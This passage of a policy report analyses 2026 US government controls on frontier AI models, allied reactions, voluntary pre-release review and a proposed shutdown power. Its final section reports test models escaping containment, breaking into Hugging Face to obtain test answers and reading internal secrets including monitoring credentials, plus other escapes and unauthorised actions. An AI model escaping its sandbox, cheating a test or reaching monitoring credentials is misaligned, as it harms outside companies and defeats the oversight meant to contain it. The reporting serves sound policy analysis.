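Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that, after the lunch, OpenAI's head of global affairs said countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum where democracies could work on safety standards. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked for an international body to set testing standards. Such a forum might help governments agree on which models are dangerous, but it would not oblige any of them to keep supplying the others.

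Allied pressure had little visible effect on how the order ended. The June exemption left out allied organisations, and foreign users got Fable back only when everybody else did. The complaints may have hastened its return behind the scenes. But if Washington had feared a breach with its allies as much as a cyberattack, it would probably have put vetted allied organisations on the first list.

### What governments paid for

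Spending and purchasing rules are better evidence of what a government thinks it needs than summit speeches, because a leader risks very little by criticising Washington there. The spending in this table comes mainly from Woodward and Rogoyski's survey, and the early June measures come from ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

| Government | Reaction in June 2026 | Costlier measures |
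|---|---|---|
| France | Asks Washington to share models; promises more money for French AI | Civil servants must replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French system (already under way) |
| United Kingdom | Asks for an exemption | £500 million to back British AI firms (April 2026); £1.1 billion hardware plan, including a £750 million supercomputer (June 2026) |
| Canada | Calls for building and diversifying | Plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies (early June) |
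| European Union | Seeks trusted-partner status | InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion; a package to support European technology (early June) |
| India | Asks for unfettered access | Support for models in Indian languages; a supercomputer with US chips and money from the United Arab Emirates |
| Japan | No public demand as prominent as the others | Large investment in domestic models and computers as a partial fallback |

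Governments had decided on nearly all of this before 12 June, so it can't be a response to the order. Macron's promise is the clearest exception, and he published no figure for it. The order may still have made existing plans easier to defend. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as another boost for the EU's sovereignty agenda.

Some of the money also buys less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, points out that France's plans rely heavily on foreign investors, including the Japanese company SoftBank, which has proposed spending up to €75 billion on data centres there. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, in which about 70 per cent of projects have at least one foreign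 partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that replaces an American cloud service with its own data centre full of American chips still depends on American suppliers.

The big programmes were still running in August, and several will take years to judge. Britain's supercomputer is due in 2030, and a consortium of British companies planned to release an open-weight national model by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the order itself has changed any national budget.

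There is even less evidence that allied countries are protected against another cutoff. Their businesses and government users had no contractual remedy when they lost access to the models. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski were still urging governments to negotiate one, which suggests that few, if any, had succeeded.

Companies reacted faster. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists three announcements that followed the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Japan's Sakana AI offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. They may be right about the timing and the slogans, but models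 take longer than a few days to train, so all three developers must have started before the order.

### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of dependence in a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence", a concept that Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI. Worldwide networks often run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). Farrell and Newman's examples were internet infrastructure and the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

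Hosted frontier models fit the theory well. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and their developers built all of the fifty highest-ranked models. In June, customers who used Fable through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, so switching to another cloud company would not have helped. The panopticon effect also applies, since a government with power over a developer might demand to see its customers' requests.

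Each use of a chokepoint also gives the other states a stronger reason to leave the hub. Woodward and Rogoyski see this in the search for other suppliers after the order.

The June cutoff differs in one way from the coercion Farrell and Newman describe, in which a state threatens others to get something from them. Washington wanted nothing from Britain or France, which lost access because of a dispute between the US government and an American company. This made their position worse in one respect, since they could not restore access by meeting a demand. Woodward and Rogoyski expect demands to come later, and they point to the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

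The incentive to leave resembles the incentive to buy insurance. Let q be the chance of losing access in a given year, D the damage that would follow, s the share of the damage that a fallback would prevent, and K the yearly cost of the fallback. A government should pay for the fallback if

q × s × D > K

In another invented example, losing access would do $2 billion of damage, and a fallback costing $50 million a year would prevent half of it. If the government estimates q at 1 per cent, the fallback prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year and isn't worth buying. At 10 per cent, it prevents an average of $100 million a year, twice its cost, and is well worth buying.

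The models are the same in both cases, and only the government's estimate of how likely Washington is to cut off access has changed. Eighteen days without Fable could raise that estimate for a decade. Some of the harm will fall on the American companies that lose those customers, as Macron warned.

### What Europe did about satellite navigation

The best historical test involves the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite network that receivers use to find their location. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, although most of its backers were American allies. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that the mere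 possibility of denial was enough to prompt these efforts.

That supports the strongest form of the theory, because Europe acted when a cut-off was only a possibility, whereas in AI one has already happened. But Europe also wanted a space industry and the business it would bring, so fear of a US cut-off does not explain all of the spending.

Galileo is also a weaker precedent for leaving than it appears, because Europeans never stopped using GPS. Many phones use both systems at once. Europe paid for the ability to carry on without GPS, and getting it took a long time. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016.

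The larger difference is that a navigation system does a fixed job. Once Galileo could locate a ship to within a few metres, Europe had what it needed, and improvements to GPS did not make Galileo less useful. A country that trained a model equal to Fable 5 would have matched the frontier of June 2026, but by the time it finished, attackers might be using something much better.

### Whether the threat to leave is empty

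If most states can't train a frontier model, Washington has little reason to take their talk of leaving seriously.

The costs support this view. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, a run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, while Britain's best public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts. A government with the money would still need a power supply, which takes years to build, and researchers, whom the leading companies pay extremely well.

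The formula gives the same answer. Suppose a national frontier programme cost $3 billion a year and, like the cheaper fallback, prevented half of the damage from losing access. If the risk of losing access were 10 per cent a year, the damage would have to reach $60 billion before the programme paid for itself as insurance.

Staying a year or two behind the frontier is far cheaper than keeping up with it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that cuts the computing needed more than twentyfold, not counting improvements in chips. Sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first often don't require the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski call an older model "a floor, not parity", since some attackers will have something better.

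States can also switch to another country's model. In a piece published after the order ended, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis says he thinks foreign customers have good reason to doubt the United States as a supplier. He expects them to choose China because Europe has too little to offer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar prediction. If these predictions are right, allies can worry Washington by threatening to switch to Chinese models, without having to train their own, though a NATO government would find it embarrassing to carry out the threat.

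It also wouldn't free them from dependence on a foreign government. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, for instance after someone used an existing one against Chinese targets. A model that a country had already downloaded would keep working, but it would slowly fall behind newer ones.

Allies have other leverage that they did not visibly use in June. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of the chips themselves. American AI developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and they can lobby the administration in ways that a foreign minister can't. But commercial pressure has limits, since officials went ahead with the order even though Anthropic had customers all over the world.

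American officials could also have involved allies in running the control. Western countries did this during the Cold War, when they coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposed a similar approach two months before the order. It argued that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and that the United States and its partners should combine several, including formal controls on access to running models, the kind of control Washington then used without them.

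### Fallbacks and guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to prepare for another cut-off while trying to prevent one through negotiation. They recommend that governments list the loss of a frontier model in their national risk registers and encourage organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, with an open-weight model in reserve. In practice, the producer countries are the United States and China, and many allied governments would not let a Chinese company host sensitive work. For those governments, the realistic reserve is a downloaded model run on computers in their own country.

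Besides the downloaded file, a government needs machines to run an open-weight model, staff, and regular practice at switching over to it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this kind of domestic capacity costs from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million. They also warn that a country short of money will almost certainly get more protection from patching its systems than from training a model.

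The US government takes similar precautions. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the order, tells American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

A Fortune (2026) piece on digital sovereignty linked to Aidan Gomez sets a stricter standard. A customer should be able to move the same system to another cloud or its own building, and keep it running if the supplier's services shut down. Gomez has an obvious interest in this definition because his Canadian company, Cohere, sells AI systems that customers run themselves. The test is still useful because a hosted model fails it even if the data centre is in Paris.

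A fallback reduces the damage from a cut-off, but Woodward and Rogoyski put the most emphasis on making a cut-off less likely. They want allied governments, alone or in groups, to negotiate assurances with Washington like those that already exist for energy and defence supplies. Washington would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt certain allied users, and provide a remedy if it broke the agreement.

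Such a promise is hard to make credible. Anthropic could promise a British customer 90 days' notice, but it could not keep that promise if an order took effect the same evening. A US administration could make the promise itself, but the next one might abandon it. The Diffusion Rule, a formal regulation that gave eighteen allies preferential treatment, lasted four months.

Even the administration that signed an agreement would be tempted to break it in an emergency. To comply, its officials would have to leave a model they believed dangerous in use while they consulted allied governments. If an attack came during the consultation, American voters and Congress would blame them for the delay, and the allies' gratitude would do little to offset that. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves explain Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, by saying that such assurances "are never fully credible".

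Allies could ask for an arrangement that doesn't depend on trust, such as a copy of the weights in a data centre they control. This would meet Gomez's standard, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from and leave Washington unable to withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. American officials would probably refuse such a request for any model they cared about.

Washington could keep its power to restrict a model in an emergency but promise that whenever it restores access to vetted American defenders, it will restore access to vetted allied defenders on the same day. Under that rule, allied members of Glasswing would have regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, along with the American companies on Lutnick's list. Officials would be much less tempted to break this promise than a promise never to cut anyone off, because it would apply only after they had judged the model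 safe enough for some users.

The two sides would still have to agree on who does the vetting. The trouble in June arose partly because officials distrusted a South Korean company that had passed Anthropic's checks, so they would be unlikely to accept another list drawn up by a company. An allied government could vet its own hospitals and water companies if it let American officials examine how it chose them.

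## Voluntary review in practice: Executive Order 14409, GPT-5.6 and the September accord

Officials who want a developer to hold back a model can ask it to. Ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models before release. From then until December, his administration dealt with the other leading developers mostly through requests and promises. Critics with very different politics came to call this a licensing system.

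### The order Trump would not sign

Trump was due to sign the first version of the order on 21 May 2026, with technology executives present. This version asked developers to give the government access to powerful new models up to 90 days before other outsiders. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

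Trump's adviser David Sacks had phoned him that morning. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that officials thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before the call he had begun to worry that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. Sacks had also said on his podcast that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos away from the public. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump too. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, replied that the two men had spoken to Trump only after he made his decision. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that OpenAI supported the order.

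The draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* already included a sentence meant to answer Sacks's worry, which says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The same sentence appears in the version Trump signed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with pressing for that language. If so, they had secured it before the ceremony collapsed.

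The length of the review changed afterwards. Companies had reportedly asked for 14 days. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, and Trump accepted a 30-day review after a meeting on Monday 1 June that Sacks joined by phone, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

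MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their models. Others in the administration had pushed for a mandatory review, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had lobbied for tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

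### What the signed order asks for

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

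The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though many news reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't say how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that a developer and the government could therefore keep a model within that small group indefinitely. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner."

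The licensing clause only stops officials from citing this section as authority for a licensing system. It does not forbid licensing under another law, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department, which had only a consultative role in designing the review, could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. The service adds that storing sensitive details of the models on federal systems would give hackers another target.

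The order also doesn't explain what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about a flaw. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might fear legal and financial retaliation. It also questions whether the government has enough experts, since CISA has lost a third of its staff.

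### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI faced these questions first, before the agencies had finished designing the review. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

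A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's test results partly support this. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

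The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not such a small group or a government check on each customer. Axios says the government approved the partners, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. That wording would allow officials to deny approving anyone.

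OpenAI complied but objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had agreed because it thought doing so was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public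 on 9 July.

### A request compared with an order

The government treated two models of similar ability very differently within two weeks.

| | Order against Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Access at the start | Nobody | About 20 companies |
| Stated legal basis | Export-control law | None |
| Way to challenge it | A customer sued | No formal decision to challenge |

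The order was faster than the request to OpenAI, and it worked even though Anthropic had refused to withdraw its models. A request works only if the developer agrees, so it would be a poor way to restrain a company that thinks the danger is imaginary. But speed mattered less in OpenAI's case because the request came before anyone outside the company had built the model into their work.

For the same reason, the request probably harmed users less per day. Nobody lost a tool in the middle of a task, and customers could keep using GPT-5.5. The main harm was a 13-day delay, which also affected defenders who could have used GPT-5.6 to find and repair flaws. Repeated requests could do much more harm. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in late June that the government's actions had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's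 *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

It is harder to say what the delay prevented. The extra time gave CAISI and outside testers another chance to find a universal jailbreak, in addition to OpenAI's automated search, which had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time. Finding one is more useful before release, because attackers haven't yet had a chance to use the model. But Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, so for the next eight days the government was keeping GPT-5.6 from people who could use a comparable model. Unless officials thought OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, restricting GPT-5.6 during that time could have removed only a small share of the risk.

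Outsiders also had much less to examine in the request to OpenAI than in Lutnick's letter, which named a legal basis that lawyers, members of the House and a customer could question. The public learned of the request from an unnamed source, a leaked memo by Altman and OpenAI's announcement. If the company had described the preview as an ordinary phased launch, few outsiders would have known that the government was involved.

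### The framework nobody published

OpenAI had described its preview as a temporary step while the government built a repeatable process, which the agencies were due to finish by 1 August. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies and told them it would not be published. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the officials also planned a public event to promote it.

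Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites people briefed on that meeting. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. Officials from several offices carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

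The handling rules address a real danger, since a stolen copy of an unreleased model could do more harm than the review prevents. Testing a nearly finished model also makes sense, because a developer may add abilities or safeguards late in training. The vague definition is harder to defend, because a developer can't plan for a review without knowing whether its model qualifies.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and a detailed threshold might reveal which attacks the NSA finds hardest to stop. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. Officials could publish who decides, how long each stage lasts and how a company can object, without revealing any test questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) made a similar distinction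 on 9 September. Its signatories accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but asked Trump to release it.

Five Democratic senators had already asked for much of this information on 3 August. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) contains nine questions for the administration and requests an unclassified answer within 30 days. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable flaw or an unacceptable ability. They also asked what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence and how it could appeal.

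Their seventh question, on informal pressure, was what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls if it refuses, and how they record such demands. Answers about the written framework would not settle this question, because the framework covers what companies volunteer to do.

In September, companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models counted as new frontier models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summarised the government's definition as "you know what I mean". In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing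 Framework* (2026).

### The September accord

The next voluntary agreement was a public accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

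The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on these, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
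| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee check its compliance |

When Stan described the agreement on 6 December, the first deadline was more than three weeks away. The commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before anyone had checked a model.

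The accord also addresses a somewhat different danger from the one behind the June order. Its controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes a model acting on its own, whereas a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital at the criminal's request is doing what its user expects. The auditors may also look at misuse, but the published wording includes no commitment to do so.

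The task force has sometimes used language that does not fit a voluntary agreement. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A State Department spokesman said in Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic earlier in the year.

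### Whether this is licensing

Three think tanks with different politics have called the government's approach licensing in all but name, and they object to different things about it.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress warns mainly about abuse of power. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that under secret rules a president could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a model whose developer competes with a company his family has invested in. Both examples are hypothetical. The center wants Congress to write a law that requires disclosure and provides for court review.

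The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody knows how to get the licence. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme was really involuntary, and saw the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. According to the paper, even the administration didn't seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with wide release of a model as capable as Mythos. The vague definitions in the August framework suggest that this was still partly true six weeks later.

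The libertarian Cato Institute opposes government approval of AI models. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that Cato analyst Juan Londoño called the order "a step in the right direction" on the day Trump signed it, but warned that the NSA director's discretion set a dangerous precedent. By 17 July he saw "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that this could be worse than an agency like the FDA, whose approvals he also dislikes. A formal regulator must follow a procedure set by Congress, give technical reasons and allow appeals, whereas a company that receives an informal request has nothing to appeal.

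The administration replies that testing is voluntary, that the executive order rules out licensing, and that companies decide when to release their models. On the day of the signing, the White House also said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would harm free speech and innovation.

Most of this is right as a description of the law. No statute required OpenAI to get consent, and it could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking the executive order. But OpenAI said it had accepted the limits because doing so was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. That reason makes sense only if the company expected that refusing would delay the model even longer. Two weeks earlier, officials had shown what they could do to a company that turned down a request. And according to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government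 had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody needed approval.

"De facto licensing" is, then, a fair description of the GPT-5.6 case. It describes the whole system less accurately, because a licence normally protects the company that holds it. Londoño infers from the Anthropic case that companies that refuse to take part in testing will face retaliation. Yet Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable before release, and that did not protect it. Developers may therefore have to satisfy the government before release without any assurance about what happens afterwards.

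The August framework and the September accord could remain voluntary or become effectively mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards once most of an industry has joined, and that companies that stay out may face pressure. The best evidence for the administration's position that review is voluntary would be a developer releasing a Mythos-class model against officials' wishes and facing no consequences.

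### Why officials prefer to ask

Officials who fear blame for both kinds of error have good reasons to prefer informal requests to formal orders. If someone misuses the model, officials can show that they limited its release and had it tested. If customers complain about the delay, they can reply that the company made the decision. An order signed by a cabinet member leaves them only the first defence. A request is also easier to drop quietly, because officials don't have to withdraw a legal document or explain what changed.

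The earlier model of the official's choice can include this. Let k be the share of a restriction's cost for which people blame the official. An official who responds to blame will then restrict a model if

w × p × r × L > k × C

In the earlier example, the restriction prevented $10 million of expected losses and cost $50 million. An official who weighs both sides fairly (w = 1) would not order it, because k is also 1 and the cost is five times the benefit. Now suppose the official can get the same restriction by asking, and people blame the company for nine tenths of the cost. The official then weighs only $5 million of cost against the $10 million benefit and makes the request, although the public still suffers a net loss of $40 million.

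But requests can also lower C, as the OpenAI case shows. If a carefully timed request costs the public only $8 million and prevents the same $10 million of losses, it is worth making even if the official takes all the blame. So we should expect governments that rely on requests to restrict more models than governments that have to issue orders, but to do less damage each time. Whether the public gains overall depends on how often officials make requests.

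OpenAI made it harder for officials to avoid blame. Altman told the public that the limited launch was "bad news" and that the government had asked for it, which raised k. A company less confident of its standing in Washington might have kept quiet. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case they faced export controls themselves. One adviser to leading developers said companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

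The same fear makes the requests effective. After the order against Anthropic, developers would think of export controls without an official needing to mention them. This lets the government avoid blame in each later case, but the requests still depend on the disputed legal power behind the June order. If a court ruled that access to a hosted model is not an export, some developers would probably cooperate less.

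### The price in fairness and predictability

The three companies that commented on the draft framework know more about the rules than their smaller competitors do. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or which organisations will be trusted partners. Semafor reports that some companies may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. That would be unfair and would weaken the government's protection against misuse.

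Most small developers don't need a review yet, since their models are well behind the frontier. The unfairness matters when one of them catches up. A start-up might spend most of its money on a strong model and then learn that it must wait another month to release it, a delay that a larger company could have planned for and easily afforded.

Organisations chosen as trusted partners can repair their systems before attackers get the model, but they can also use it to build products before their competitors do. Just Security notes that within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. Just Security also argues that large developers may prefer this arrangement to a general law because they have access to the White House and can influence who else is chosen. OpenAI's public objection counts against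 this argument in the case of GPT-5.6, though a company can dislike one restriction and still benefit from the system.

The process is also less predictable, partly because outsiders can't tell whose approval counts. The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, but Altman also had to satisfy the Commerce Secretary. Bessent and Cairncross clashed over how to respond to powerful models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A developer that reached an agreement with one of them could not be sure the other would respect it.

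The five senators argued that if businesses and allies can't predict whether an American model will stay available, they may leave it out of important systems or choose a Chinese one. The request to OpenAI probably did less of this kind of damage than the order against Anthropic, because it delayed a new model without removing one that customers already used. But a hospital that wants to know when it can use the next model to check its own software has no published procedure to consult.

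## The July 2026 containment failure and the bills for a government shutdown power

Voluntary review starts when a developer wants to release a model. On 21 July 2026, twelve days after GPT-5.6 reached the public, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into another company's computers. Two days later, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to switch off a model.

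### A test that reached another company

According to OpenAI (2026), it was measuring how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, could attack software. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had weakened their usual refusals and left off the filters that customers encounter. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it to get them.

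Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and was already containing the damage when the two companies' security teams made contact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

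The day before this disclosure, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. An outside vendor had mistakenly given those models internet access, so they did not have to break out, according to an opinion article on a congressman's website (Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026)). Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

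Nobody set out to harm Hugging Face, so this was not misuse.

### Why the rules on release did not help

OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 would never have started. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone through government testing before its release, but OpenAI ran it in this test without the safeguards that customers get. Taking the model away from customers would not have protected Hugging Face. Restricting public access removes none of the risk of this kind of accident, so r is zero.

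More testing can even add to the danger, because tests like AISI's switch off a model's safeguards and so rely on containment to prevent harm. Governments would be foolish to give up the tests for that reason, but a rule meant to prevent another failure like July's has to cover how developers contain models they use only internally.

### Blame and the speed of the response

OpenAI took responsibility quickly. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote of "a significant security incident". The headline puts some of the blame on the model, as did Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who warned that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". Calling the models rogue leaves out OpenAI's part. The company had told them to attack software and had made them less likely to refuse, and they then went much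 further than it intended.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation. He concluded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender needed broad access to AI. This conclusion suits his company, whose business is sharing models, but it weighs against a government power to switch models off.

On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Two weeks later, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass his bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). In early August, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and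 other companies called on the government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

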